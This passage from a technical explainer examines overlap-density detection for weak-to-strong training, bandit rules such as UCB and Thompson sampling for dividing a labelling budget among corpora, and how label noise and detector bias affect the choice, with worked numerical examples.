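Nobody knows what share of the examples in any of these datasets contains a cue that only the larger model can use, so the 77 per cent figure for Amazon reviews can't be taken as the true share. Shin and colleagues' evidence is indirect: training on more flagged examples generally produced a better strong model.

A high share also does not mean there is much to gain. If the flags are right, only 8 per cent of the Amazon examples are hard-only. If the weak model gets half of those wrong and the test reviews have the same mix, correcting all these mistakes would raise accuracy by only about 4 percentage points.

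The counts for these three datasets varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 105, 52 and 43 flagged examples. The same algorithm was much less stable on some of the WRENCH datasets. On IMDb film reviews, it flagged an average of 4,485 of 10,000 examples, with a standard deviation of 2,621, so a single run provides very little information about that corpus.

### Do the flags depend on the model?

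In the transfer test, flags from a four-layer network were also useful to XGBoost's decision trees, which suggests that the flags don't depend entirely on one network's activations. If they did, the team would have to repeat the detection whenever it changed the strong model.

Shin and colleagues also repeated the WRENCH experiment without a neural network, running the detector on the raw inputs and training XGBoost. The results were noisier, which they attribute to poorer representations, but accuracy still tended to rise with the share of flagged examples.

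Both tests compare trends in accuracy, not the flags, so they don't show that two representations would flag the same examples. The labeller was Snorkel throughout, and moving from a small network to decision trees is very different from moving between two large language models. If the team replaces its small model, it should run the detector again, because the replacement can change which patterns count as easy.

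### A cut where there is no division

Shin and colleagues found the cuts with a software package called ruptures. According to the package's reference page, Centre Borelli's *Binary segmentation*, a user can specify either the number of cuts or a penalty. A user who asks for one cut gets the best one available, however little it improves the fit. With a penalty, the software returns a cut only if it improves the fit enough. Shin and colleagues don't state which option they chose.

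The choice matters for a corpus with no real groups. Suppose the confidences are spread evenly. The best single cut is then in the middle, so half of the examples become "hard-only". If the similarity scores of the rest are also spread evenly, the algorithm flags half of those as overlap points. The detected overlap density is then 25 per cent even if the corpus contains no overlap points, which is not far below HellaSwag's 31 per cent and well above PAWS's 13 per cent. A penalty would guard against this, but someone would have to choose its size.

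### What low confidence can mean

A weak model can be unsure for reasons unrelated to a hard pattern. The passage may be cut off halfway, irrelevant to the claim, or ambiguous, like passage 4 in the table. A real corpus of forum threads will have plenty of examples with neither the easy nor the hard pattern. These end up in the hard-only group, and the similarity cut then flags confident examples that resemble them.

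The opposite error is also possible, because a model can be confident when it is only guessing. In the image task that Oh and colleagues analyse, the linear weak model is right on exactly half of the hard-only points. When the two signals in such a point cancel out, the model's output depends only on the noise patch. The result doesn't limit the size of that output, so a model with large weights could be very confident and still be right only half the time. A confidence threshold would then misclassify these points.

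Recalibrating a model adjusts its stated confidence to better match how often it is right. This can move the cut even if the examples stay in the same order, because the method uses the distances between scores. For example, if confidences are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the cut falls at 0.75 and half of the examples count as hard-only. If the same confidences are converted to log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the confidence), the best cut corresponds to a confidence of about 0.87, and about three-quarters of the examples count as hard-only.

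Similarity has a comparable weakness. Two passages can have similar activations just because they share a topic, such as heart disease, or a journal's template. If most of the low-confidence abstracts are about heart disease, the algorithm may flag plain statements about heart disease that contain no statistics. Other researchers use a model's internal activations to predict whether individual pseudolabels are correct, but even an accurate predictor would not distinguish the useful points from easy-only ones, which also have correct labels.

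The confidence score also assumes a fixed set of answers. A model that writes out a solution would need a different measure of confidence, and Shin and colleagues leave generative tasks such as reasoning to future work.

### Can the team compare flags from different corpora?

Each of these errors matters more because it does not affect all five corpora equally. The algorithm sets its cuts from the examples it receives, so the same confidence can have different consequences in different corpora. If the weak model's confidences run evenly from 0.80 to 0.98 on encyclopedia articles and from 0.52 to 0.90 on forum threads, the cut falls at 0.89 for the encyclopedia and 0.71 for the forum. A passage with a confidence of 0.85 is then "hard-only" in the encyclopedia but well above the cut in the forum.

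Small batches make this worse. In the published pseudocode for choosing among sources, the algorithm draws each batch from a single source and runs the detector on that batch alone. The average batch size in the language experiments ranged from 12 for QuaRTz, a set of questions about qualitative relationships, to 98 for a collection of tweets. By default, Centre Borelli's software considers a cut only at every fifth position. In a batch of 12, the confidence cut could then fall only after the fifth or tenth example. The tenth leaves too few examples to cut again, while the fifth leaves seven, and the similarity cut could fall only after the fifth of those. The algorithm would then flag exactly two examples, whatever their similarity scores. Anyone who reuses the released code should check whether it cuts each batch separately, and with which settings.

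The experiments on real text don't test how comparable the flags are across different corpora. Shin and colleagues ran the detector on one dataset at a time and divided each dataset into two artificial sources, with 90 per cent flagged examples in one and 10 per cent in the other. Both sources therefore had the same task, style and range of topics, whereas the team's encyclopedia articles and forum threads have much less in common.

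The team could instead pool a sample from all five corpora and set one pair of cuts for the whole pool, so that a confidence of 0.85 is treated the same way in every corpus. But passages from the same corpus tend to resemble one another, so a corpus that supplies most of the low-confidence passages could also receive most of the flags. Requiring each passage to resemble a hard-only passage from a different corpus would reduce that effect, though it would also miss hard patterns that occur in only one corpus. Whichever version it uses, the team should read a few dozen flagged passages from each corpus. A person can see whether a passage contains a hazard ratio or merely mentions the same disease without knowing the true label.

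## How should a labelling budget be divided among corpora?

To score a corpus by its detected overlap density, the team must use part of its budget to sample that corpus. Sampling too little may lead it to rank the corpora wrongly, but sampling too much leaves less budget for the best one. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler choosing among them learns what each one pays only by playing it. A bandit algorithm is a rule for choosing repeatedly among such options while learning their value. Its regret is the reward lost by not always choosing the best option.

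Shin and colleagues treat the choice of corpus as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the reward for choosing a corpus is the share of the batch flagged as overlap points. They choose among the corpora with a standard algorithm, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule.

### The upper-confidence-bound rule

The team first fixes the number of rounds, T, and the number of examples in each round's batch. It draws one batch from every source, has the weak model label it and runs the overlap detector. Before each later round, it gives every source a score:

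score = detected overlap density so far + √(2 × ln T / n)

n is the number of earlier rounds that drew from that source. The next batch comes from the source with the highest score. After the last round, the strong model trains on every batch the team has drawn, including those from poor sources.

The square-root term is a bonus for sources that the team has sampled little. It makes the rule treat each source as about as good as the evidence allows, a principle that *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls optimism in the face of uncertainty. If an optimistic score is right, the team has found a good source, and if it is wrong, the score falls as more batches from that source shrink the bonus.

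The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is far from its expected value. With this bonus, the chance that a source's average over a given number of rounds is off by more than the bonus is at most 2/T⁴, or about one in three million for 50 rounds. Being this cautious uses up a large share of the labels when the budget is small.

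### Fifty rounds with five sources

Shin and colleagues tried the rule on synthetic data with five sources, whose overlap densities were 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.8. In each source, half the remaining points were easy-only and half were hard-only. The experiment ran for 50 rounds of 100 examples each. The rule chose the best source more often as the rounds went on, and the strong model became more accurate than it did with randomly chosen sources.

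Suppose that every batch's flagged share equals its source's density. After one round each, every source has a bonus of 2.80, far more than any two densities can differ. The best source scores 3.60 and the others score between 2.85 and 3.00. The sixth round goes to the best source, and its score drops to 2.78, below all the others. The next four rounds go to the poor sources, so after ten rounds the rule has sampled every source twice.

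The preference for the best source builds up slowly from there. It has had 8 of the first 20 rounds, and 27 of the full 50:

| Overlap density | Rounds received | Final bonus | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 27 | 0.54 | 1.34 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| 0.15 | 6 | 1.14 | 1.29 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.30 |

The final scores are close together because the rule always samples the source with the highest score, and that score then falls. The rule collects about 2,450 overlap points in 5,000 examples, a mean overlap density of 0.49. Sampling the five sources evenly would collect about 1,300 (0.26), and an oracle that knew the best source from the start would collect about 4,000 (0.80).

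### Should the bonus count rounds or examples?

Much of the gap between 0.49 and 0.80 arises because n counts rounds rather than examples, so a batch of 100 examples reduces the bonus no more than a batch of 12 would. If the 100 examples were independent observations, n could count examples, and every bonus would be ten times smaller. After the first five rounds, the best source would score 1.08 and the next best 0.48. The rule would then choose the best source in every remaining round, for a total of 46 rounds, and the mean density would be 0.75.

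The flags within a batch are not independent if the detector sets its cutoffs from that batch, as it does in the published pseudocode. One unusual gap in the confidence scores can move a cutoff and change dozens of flags at once, so a hundred flags from one such batch provide less information than a hundred independent flags.

The standard correction for this in survey statistics divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the batch size and ρ is the correlation between two flags in the same batch. With a correlation of 0.1, a batch of 100 flags counts as about 9 independent ones. The table applies each way of counting to the same five sources.

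| What the bonus counts | Bonus after one round | Rounds for the best source | Mean density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 2.80 | 27 | 0.49 |
| Examples, with a correlation of 0.1 | 0.92 | 42 | 0.69 |
| Examples, if independent | 0.28 | 46 | 0.75 |

Shin and colleagues do not report this correlation, but the team could estimate it by drawing several batches from one corpus and measuring how much the flagged share varies. The team could also remove the correlation by setting both cuts on a pooled sample beforehand and comparing every new example with the same fixed group of hard-only examples. One randomly drawn example would then no longer affect another's flag, so counting examples would be justified. Neither change would help with a detector that consistently flags too much of one corpus, because more batches would only repeat the error.

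### What does the regret bound promise?

Shin and colleagues prove that, with K sources, the expected average regret after t rounds is at most of order √(K × ln T / t). Average regret here is the best source's density minus the mean density of everything drawn so far.

The rule picks a source whose score is at least as high as the best source's score. Except in the rare cases where an average differs from the true density by more than its bonus, the best source's score is at least its true density, so the chosen source's density falls short of the best by at most twice its own bonus. Adding up these shortfalls over all the rounds gives the bound.

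The phrase "of order" leaves out a constant, which matters when the budget is small. The proof gives 2 × √(K × ln T / t), but one step drops a factor of √2, so the constant should be about 2.83. For five sources and 50 rounds, the bound is 1.25 as printed and 1.77 when corrected. Densities lie between 0 and 1, so the regret can never exceed 1, and neither value narrows that range. The actual regret in the worked example is 0.31.

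With five sources, the corrected bound falls below 1 only after about 215 rounds, and below 0.1 after about 43,000. If the team split its 50,000 pairs into 500 batches of 100, the bound would be 0.71, which is useful only if the best corpus has an overlap density above 0.71. The theorem shows that regret shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but the team can't use it to determine whether its budget is large enough.

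The theorem also assumes that the flagged share equals the true overlap density on average. If the detector is biased, the rule converges on the corpus with the highest flagged share, even if another corpus has a higher overlap density. The theorem doesn't cover the strong model's accuracy, which depends on more than density.

### The tests on language data

Shin and colleagues tested the rule with the same 19 language datasets and pair of models as in their overlap experiments. They ran it for 25 rounds on each dataset's two artificial sources, one with 90 per cent flagged examples and the other with 10 per cent. They compared it with random sampling and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

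Shin et al. highlight two datasets where the rule produced a better strong model than random sampling did: the Amazon product reviews and DREAM, a set of multiple-choice questions about dialogues. They don't always expect such results, because a dataset may have very few overlap points or the detector may be too noisy. In a blog post, Shin is less guarded and writes that the rule "consistently" identifies the source denser in overlap points.

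The rule and random sampling probably produced very different training sets. If each batch's flagged share matched its source's, the rule would draw from the denser source in 21 of the 25 rounds and reach a mean density of 0.77, while random sampling would average 0.50. A gain on Amazon reviews or DREAM therefore suggests that small batches are enough for the rule to identify the denser source, and that the strong model learns more from flagged examples, as it generally did in the earlier experiments.

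The experiment is partly circular because the same detector both created the difference between the sources and measured it. It therefore doesn't show that the detector can tell which of two real corpora is better. If the detector had flagged long examples for no good reason, one source would be full of long examples, and the rule would still correctly find it. The strong model's accuracy is the only independent check, and it tests only whether flagged examples are better than unflagged ones from the same dataset.

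The researchers might have picked the same source by simply choosing the one with the higher average weak-model confidence, without the similarity scores or the second cut. In HellaSwag, the dataset of scene endings, the weak model had low confidence on about 86 per cent of the unflagged examples. If the researchers drew the unflagged examples at random, low-confidence examples would make up about 9 per cent of the denser source and 77 per cent of the other. Shin and colleagues compared their rule only with random sampling, so their results don't show what overlap detection adds to a preference for confident labels.

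No one appears to have since published an experiment that runs the rule on separate real corpora with a weak labeller. Shin and colleagues' conference poster doesn't list such a test among its next steps.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning with correct labels. *ClusterUCB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) grouped a mixture of eight instruction datasets into 150 clusters and used a version of UCB, a bandit algorithm, to decide which clusters to search for useful examples. The reward estimated how much an example would improve the model on a labelled validation set. They scored 20 per cent of the examples and trained Llama 2 7B on the best quarter of those. The model averaged 36.8 per cent on four benchmarks, compared with 36.3 when they scored every example and 34.6 when they scored a random 20 per cent. So a bandit can direct a search through real text when the reward is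 informative. No one has tested whether detected overlap density is informative enough across corpora.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, the oldest bandit algorithm, uses random draws instead of a bonus. The team keeps a probability distribution for the value of each source, draws a random number from each, and samples the source with the highest number. A little-known source has a wide distribution, so its number is sometimes the highest. As evidence builds up, the distributions narrow and the team picks poor sources less often. According to *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025), Thompson sampling often does better than UCB in practice, although its theoretical guarantees came much later and are generally slightly weaker.

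Miao and Sankaran (2022) used a reward-based method to choose training data before anyone had studied source selection for weak labellers. In each round, they added a batch from one source, updated the model and measured its accuracy on labelled target data. The reward was 1 if accuracy rose and 0 otherwise. In a test on Californian house prices, the method consistently had a lower error than random selection. When they simulated sources that all followed the same relationship, it had no advantage, as one would expect.

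Their medical test shows that a bandit can find the right source and still gain little. The task was to detect tumours in images from five hospitals, with hospital 5 as the target. When each hospital was a source, the bandit took most of its data from hospital 5. Yet the model was about as accurate when the researchers divided the images into arbitrary groups instead, probably because every group then contained some images from hospital 5. In a follow-up that started from a model trained on the other four hospitals, choosing by hospital overtook the alternatives within ten rounds, but adding more hospital 5 images to the pool barely helped it further. The model seems to have needed some data from the target hospital, but not much.

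The team could use Thompson sampling with detected overlap as the reward, which would avoid the retraining and the need for labelled target data. The team would still have to decide how many observations one batch counts as. If a batch from the 0.8 source counts as one observation, the estimate starts near 0.6 with a wide spread, and poor sources will often be chosen next. If it counts as 100, they almost never will be. Thompson sampling also suits a team that draws several batches at once, because repeated random draws can pick different sources, whereas UCB picks the same source until its scores change.

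### Finding the best source and then committing

UCB is designed to keep the average density high throughout, as if every batch had to go into the training set. The team could instead sample each corpus, choose one, and spend the rest of the budget there.

In the synthetic case, taking one batch from each source and then 45 from the best would give a mean density of 0.75, compared with 0.49 under the published rule. The best source is easy to identify there because it has four times the density of the next. If the two best corpora instead had densities of 0.40 and 0.30, a team with 100 independent flags from each would rank them in the wrong order about 7 per cent of the time. This would rise to about a third of the time if the flags were so closely linked that 100 gave only as much information as 9 independent ones. With 400 independent flags from each, the team would almost never get the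 order wrong. Choosing the wrong one of these two corpora would lower the density by only 0.1, though, so the team needs a large sample only if that difference matters.

*Hierarchical Dataset Selection for High-Quality Data Sharing* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses Thompson sampling to choose a group of datasets, such as those from one institution, and then a dataset within it. Each result updates the estimate for the whole group, so the method can give up on an unpromising institution without trying all of its datasets. At the end, it commits to the datasets whose estimated value is above a chosen threshold. On five collections of digit images, it reached an average accuracy of 78 per cent, compared with 52 to 61 per cent for four methods that select individual images. The rewards were accuracies measured on labelled images, which are much more direct evidence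 than overlap flags.

A team that uses UCB can still discard the batches from poor sources at the end. In the synthetic case, this would leave 2,700 examples at a density of 0.80 instead of 5,000 at 0.49. The smaller set has fewer overlap points, 2,160 against about 2,450. But in the simplified image task that Oh and colleagues analysed, the strong model's error depends on the number of examples times the square of the density, which is about 1,730 for the smaller set and 1,200 for the larger. The trade-off will differ for text, so the team should train on both sets if it can.

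The choice between these approaches depends on what the budget pays for. A team that already owns the text and can run the weak model cheaply can label several hundred examples from each corpus and then commit. If the team must buy each batch, a bandit makes more sense because abandoning a poor corpus early saves money. If training is the only bottleneck, the weak model can label all five corpora in full, so the team doesn't need to explore.

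### When is a mixture better?

The mean overlap density of a mixture of corpora is always below that of its densest source, so maximizing overlap density will never lead to a mixture, except as a by-product of exploring. Any argument for mixing must therefore be based on something other than density.

One reason to divide the budget is that the large model may learn different skills from different corpora. Suppose it learns to use hazard ratios from the news reports and to follow negation from the reading tests, and both skills matter equally on the test set. Suppose also that the benefit of each corpus grows with the square root of its number of overlap points, so that the first thousand help more than the next. If the densities are 0.40 for the news reports and 0.30 for the reading tests, the best division is 57 per cent news reports and 43 per cent reading tests. Maximizing density would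 put the whole budget into the news reports. If the model learned the same skill from both corpora, however, adding the less dense one would only dilute the training set.

Mixing also protects against a bad ranking. In *CALIBUDGET*, Chang and Wu (2026) guarantee each source a minimum number of examples and divide the rest of the budget according to a score. The score rises with the model's error on 100 labelled examples from the source and with the amount of data the source has left. It falls if the error estimate is unstable, which they check by repeatedly resampling the 100 examples. UCB instead gives a larger bonus to sources with more uncertain estimates. The difference makes sense because Chang and Wu divide the budget only once, so they can't correct a mistake in a later round.

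A test of this method divided 10,000 correctly labelled examples among eight sources of commonsense questions. The minimum allocations for each source took 9,069 of them, so the score affected only the other 931. Sensible divisions gave similar results. Llama 2 7B averaged 71.9 per cent with this method and 71.1 per cent with an equal split.

A floor on each corpus's share of the budget lowers the mean density if the ranking is right. Suppose the team spends half of its budget equally on five corpora with the densities from the synthetic case, and divides the other half in proportion to density. The mean density is then about 0.40, compared with 0.75 for committing to one corpus after labelling a batch from each. If the ranking is wrong, the floor ensures that the best corpus still supplies at least a tenth of the examples. How large the floor should be depends on how much the team trusts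 the detector, and the evidence so far doesn't justify much trust.

### Sources that run out or lose their value

The UCB formula treats every source as inexhaustible. Each of the team's corpora is larger than the whole budget, so none can run out, but smaller collections can. This may have affected the published experiments. The detector flagged about 663 examples in PAWS, the paraphrase dataset, so a source with 90 per cent flagged examples could contain at most 737. At the average batch size of 51, that is about 14 batches, while the rule would draw about 21. The published pseudocode doesn't specify whether the researchers put examples back after drawing them. If they did, the strong model would have trained on some examples more than once.

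Finding the best source can lose most of its benefit if that source is small. If the 0.8 source in the synthetic case held only 1,000 examples, even an oracle would have to take the other 4,000 from sources with densities of 0.2 or less. Even if the 0.2 source could supply all 4,000, the mean density would be only 0.32. By Oh and colleagues' measure, training on the 1,000 examples from the 0.8 source alone would be better than adding the other 4,000. The team should therefore treat its budget as a maximum and check whether later batches are worth including.

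A source can also lose its value before it runs out of documents. Once the strong model has learned to use hazard ratios, another thousand reports with hazard ratios may teach it little. The bandit's reward will not reflect this, because overlap density depends on the text, the weak model and the detector, not on what the strong model has learned. The regret bound still holds because the reward stays constant as the strong model learns, but it measures regret in overlap density, which no longer tracks what the team wants.

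Measuring the strong model's progress instead would fix that, but the guarantee would no longer hold. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) discusses this problem for language-model agents that choose which other agents to learn from. The agents' skills change as they learn, so the standard UCB guarantees don't apply. Miao and Sankaran's reward has the same problem, since no source can keep raising the model's accuracy once the model stops improving.

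Some newer algorithms are designed for rewards that change. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes versions of UCB for fine-tuning, where the reward typically rises and then levels off. Some of these versions detect sudden changes. In pretraining, *AC-ODM* (2025) adjusts the mixture at every step according to the state of the model. Wang and colleagues recalculate rewards during training in one version of their method, because an example's estimated usefulness soon goes out of date.

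All of these need a signal from the strong model, and a signal based only on pseudolabels could reward that model for copying the weak model's mistakes. A cheaper option is for the team to pause after, say, 10,000, 20,000 and 35,000 pairs, train the strong model on the pairs labelled so far, and test it on a small set of abstracts with true labels. If accuracy has stopped rising while the leading corpus still has the highest overlap density, the next batch should come from a different corpus.

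## What do errors in the weak labels cost while corpora are being compared?

The weak model's wrong labels make the large model trained on them less accurate. Its errors in the confidences or the overlap flags can also make a poor corpus look better than a good one before any training. More examples can make up for some wrong labels, but they can't correct a biased comparison.

### What random errors cost

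The simplest case is a two-way task in which every label has the same chance, h, of being wrong, whatever the passage contains. Suppose one classifier is wrong on 10 per cent of passages and another on 20 per cent. Measured against true labels, they are 10 points apart. Measured against labels with random errors, each classifier disagrees with this share of the labels:

disagreement rate = h + (1 − 2h) × true error rate

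This is because a right answer disagrees with a flipped label, and a wrong answer disagrees with an unflipped one. If h is 35 per cent, the two classifiers disagree with 38 and 41 per cent of the labels, so the better one is still ahead, but only by 3 points.

The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 3 points takes about 11 times as many examples as a gap of 10. In general:

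effective sample size = n × (1 − 2h)²

The factor goes back to a 1988 paper by Angluin and Laird. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) proves it for a learner that chooses the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels from a finite list. If the list includes a perfect classifier, the number of labels enough to guarantee a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − 2h)². *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves that no method can improve on this dependence in a related problem.

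By this formula, 10,000 labels with a 35 per cent error rate are worth about 900 true labels, and 2,000 labels with a 10 per cent error rate are worth 1,280, so the smaller corpus is better. If the larger corpus had an error rate of 30 per cent, it would be worth 1,600. The two corpora are equally valuable when the larger one has an error rate of about 32 per cent, so a mistake of a few points in estimating that rate can change the choice.

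The team could also train on both corpora. If all the labels count equally, similar reasoning gives the value of the pool:

effective sample size of a pool = (sum of n × (1 − 2h) over the corpora)² / total number of labels

The 12,000 labels together are worth about 1,760, more than either corpus alone. But if the larger corpus had a 45 per cent error rate, the pool would be worth about 560, less than half as much as the smaller corpus alone. Adding labels that are almost random can therefore be worse than leaving them out, unless the team gives them less weight in training.

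The same factor applies when people do the labelling. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) derives it for labels from randomly chosen workers, and compares that approach with having several workers vote on each example, which takes about as many labels in total. Voting can't help a team with one weak model, because the model would repeat its mistakes in every vote.

### Errors that follow a pattern

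Suppose the small model accepts any claim that shares enough words with its passage, and that this habit causes all its errors, which affect 10 per cent of pairs. Compare a classifier that is always right with one that copies the word-matching habit:

| Errors in the labels | Disagreement of the classifier that is always right | Disagreement of the classifier that matches words |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 10% | 18% |
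| 10%, all from word matching | 10% | 0% |

The correct classifier fits the labels 8 points better than the wrong one when the errors are random, but 10 points worse when the errors follow a pattern. In the second case, more examples only strengthen the evidence for the wrong classifier.

Label errors can be manageable even when they are more likely on some examples than on others. Diochnos describes Massart noise, in which each example has its own chance of a wrong label, always below one half. The correct classifier still has the lowest expected disagreement with the noisy labels. Even an adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt makes learning no harder than random flips do, provided that a random draw decides which labels the adversary may change. In both cases, the correct label is still the more likely one for every example. This condition fails wherever a weak model is consistently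 wrong.

The strong model may still correct such errors if similar passages have correct labels, as in the expansion argument of Lang and colleagues. Yao and colleagues find a limit to this correction in a mathematical model where pre-training has already brought the strong model near the right answer. The pull towards that answer weakens as the strong model approaches it, while the weak model's bias can stay the same size. If the pull is μ times the remaining distance and the bias is at most φ, guaranteed progress stops at a distance of φ/μ. Halving φ would halve that distance, but doubling the number of pseudolabels from the same weak model would not change it.

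Closely imitating the weak model also limits the gain. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how far the strong model's error can fall below the weak model's, and the limit shrinks as the two models disagree less. The team can use this as a check without true labels. If the trained large model agrees with nearly all of the small model's labels on fresh passages from a corpus, it can't be correcting many of them. Disagreement doesn't prove a gain, though, because the large model may be making new mistakes.

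### Why the cleanest corpus may teach little

The effective sample size counts all labels together, whichever pattern they help the large model learn. If a team wants the large model to use a hard pattern, only examples with that pattern are relevant. Suppose the team labels 50,000 pairs from either the encyclopedia or the news reports. The weak model is wrong on 5 per cent of pairs with an easy pattern and 45 per cent of pairs with only a hard pattern, and its errors are random within each group.

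| | Encyclopedia articles | News reports |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-only points | 99% | 48% |
| Overlap points | 1% | 30% |
| Hard-only points | 0% | 22% |
| Weak model's error rate | 5% | 13.8% |
| Effective sample, all labels | 40,500 | 26,200 |
| Effective sample for the hard pattern | 405 | 8,200 |

The encyclopedia has fewer label errors and a larger effective sample overall, but for learning the hard pattern, the news reports' effective sample is about 20 times as large as the encyclopedia's. It would grow to about 12,150 if the team could remove the hard-only pairs, whose labels are mostly guesses.

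### How a biased detector reverses a ranking

Ranking corpora by overlap density avoids the pull towards clean but easy text only if the detector works equally well on all of them. A detector has a hit rate, the share of true overlap points that it flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of other points that it flags by mistake. Together with the true density, they determine the detected density:

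detected density = true density × hit rate + (1 − true density) × false-alarm rate

Suppose source A has a true density of 0.50 and source B has 0.35, but the detector behaves differently on each:

| Per 1,000 examples | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| True overlap points | 500 | 350 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 20% |
| Overlap points flagged | 300 | 315 |
| Other points flagged | 50 | 130 |
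| Detected density | 0.35 | 0.445 |

Source A is better, but B has the higher score, so the team chooses B. A larger sample makes this mistake more likely. If the flags are independent, B scores higher about 92 per cent of the time with 100 examples from each source, and almost always with 1,000. The bandit rule from the previous section would also lead the team to choose B.

The order reverses because the detector's error rates differ between the sources, not because they are high. If the detector had a 60 per cent hit rate and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate on both sources, A would score 0.35 and B 0.275. The order would be right, but the gap would be half its true size, so the team would need about four times as many examples to detect it.

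Real corpora could plausibly differ in this way. Unfamiliar vocabulary in the scientific abstracts could lower the small model's confidence, and therefore its hit rate. A shared topic, such as heart disease, could raise its false-alarm rate on the news reports.

The harm from choosing the wrong corpus depends on how the team uses the flags. If it trains on everything it draws, as in the published algorithm, 50,000 pairs from B contain 17,500 overlap points, while the same number from A contain 25,000. If it trains only on flagged examples, B supplies slightly more overlap points than A for each 1,000 examples drawn, but 29 per cent of B's flagged examples are false alarms, compared with 14 per cent of A's.

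If the team knew both error rates for each source, it could recover the true density:

true density = (detected density − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives the correct values, 0.50 for A and 0.35 for B. The rates must come from the corpus being corrected. Applying A's rates to B gives 0.69, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected score. To estimate the rates, someone has to read a sample of flagged and unflagged passages from every corpus and note which patterns they contain.

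### Which detection errors do the most damage?

False alarms also affect training, and some kinds are much worse than others. Shin and colleagues tested this on their synthetic data by training the strong model on supposed overlap points, a fixed share of which were actually easy-only or hard-only points. These errors were all easy-only in one version, all hard-only in another, and half of each in a third. The researchers enlarged the training set ten points at a time and measured how quickly accuracy rose.

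Hard-only errors did the most harm, and the mixture also slowed learning. Easy-only errors made little difference at low rates but caused a clear loss once they reached about 30 per cent of the set. Shin and colleagues attribute that loss to the strong model putting too much weight on the easy features when so many examples contain only those features.

The pool formula helps explain why hard-only errors are worse. Suppose the detector flags 200 points, and the weak model is wrong on 5 per cent of the true overlap points and guesses on the hard-only ones.

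| What the 200 flagged points contain | Effective sample for the hard pattern |
|---|---|
| 200 overlap | 162 |
| 140 overlap, 60 easy-only | 113 |
| 140 overlap, 30 easy-only, 30 hard-only | 93 |
| 140 overlap, 60 hard-only | 79 |

Easy-only and hard-only points both waste places in the training set, but a hard-only point also adds a random label to the pattern the strong model is trying to learn. At high rates, easy-only points cause extra loss through how the model divides its weight between features, and the formula doesn't capture this.

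This suggests a strict confidence cut, which keeps out most of the hard-only points, and a more lenient similarity cut. But a strict confidence cut also rejects overlap points on which the weak model is somewhat unsure, and unfamiliar corpora will have more of these. The team might get a cleaner training set but a more biased ranking. It could avoid this by using one pair of cuts to compare corpora and a stricter pair to choose training examples. Shin and colleagues' experiment can't settle whether this would work, because it had only one source and so measured the harm to training but not to the ranking.

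### When an imperfect model chooses and people label

Overlap detection relies on the weak model both to choose examples and to label them. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) separate these tasks in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*. They start with a pool of unlabelled examples and a surrogate, an imperfect model that predicts labels better than chance. They use the surrogate's predictions to choose which examples to keep, then obtain true labels for those examples and train a new model on them.

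In one experiment, the new model's final test error was about the same whether a stronger or a weaker surrogate guided the selection of images. The pool held 34,345 images in two classes. The stronger surrogate had trained on 14,720 images outside the pool and the weaker one on 1,472. The new model was a logistic regression on 2,048 numbers that a pretrained network computed from each image. With a good selection method, 40 per cent of the pool was enough to come close to the test error from the full pool, and some selections did better than the full pool.

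The paper also shows in theory that a more accurate surrogate doesn't always lead to a better selection of examples. Simply substituting the surrogate's probabilities into a selection rule designed for the true label probabilities, the obvious method, isn't always the best use of an imperfect model. A simpler explanation may be enough for the image experiment. Selection depends mainly on how examples rank by uncertainty, and two surrogates can produce similar rankings even if one is much more accurate.

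Whether to prefer hard or easy examples depends on how many examples there are per model parameter. When examples greatly outnumber parameters, hard examples, those whose labels the surrogate predicts with the least certainty, are better in theory. Suppose, for example, that the task is to estimate the slope of a line through the origin from noisy points whose inputs are spread evenly around zero. The points furthest from zero are the most informative. By the paper's formulas, the outermost tenth carries about 27 per cent of the full sample's information about the slope, while a random tenth carries 10 per cent.

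When the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples, easier examples are sometimes better. Even where a moderate preference for hard examples helps, taking only the hardest can fail badly. Kolossov and colleagues still consider uncertainty a good starting point for selecting examples in most problems.

That advice depends on having true labels. Pseudolabels are least accurate on the hard examples, and at a 45 per cent error rate each pseudolabel is worth only a hundredth of a true label.

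The result about surrogates applies only partly here, because a more accurate small model would still label corpora more accurately even if it didn't choose better ones. The images also came from a single pool, so the experiment doesn't show whether a poor surrogate would favour one source over another, as the detector does in the example with sources A and B.

### Weak models on unfamiliar text

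The corrupted photographs described earlier were an artificial case of a weak model labelling unfamiliar data. Jeon and colleagues also tested natural changes, such as new camera locations or hospitals. In each test, they trained the strong model on pseudolabelled data from the new setting and measured its accuracy on other examples from that setting.

| Data | What was new to the weak model | Weak model | Strong model trained on its labels | Strong ceiling |
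|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | Camera location | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tumour images | Hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images | Time period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |
| Everyday photographs | Nothing | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Amazon reviews | Reviewers | 68.2% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| Amazon reviews | Nothing | 69.7% | 70.2% | 71.3% |

In the three unfamiliar image settings, the strong model gained at most 3 points, although the ceiling was at least 30 points above the weak model. On familiar photographs it gained 12 points. These are different datasets, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference. Combining three weak models with learned weights raised accuracy on the satellite images to 29.5 per cent, only about half the ceiling.

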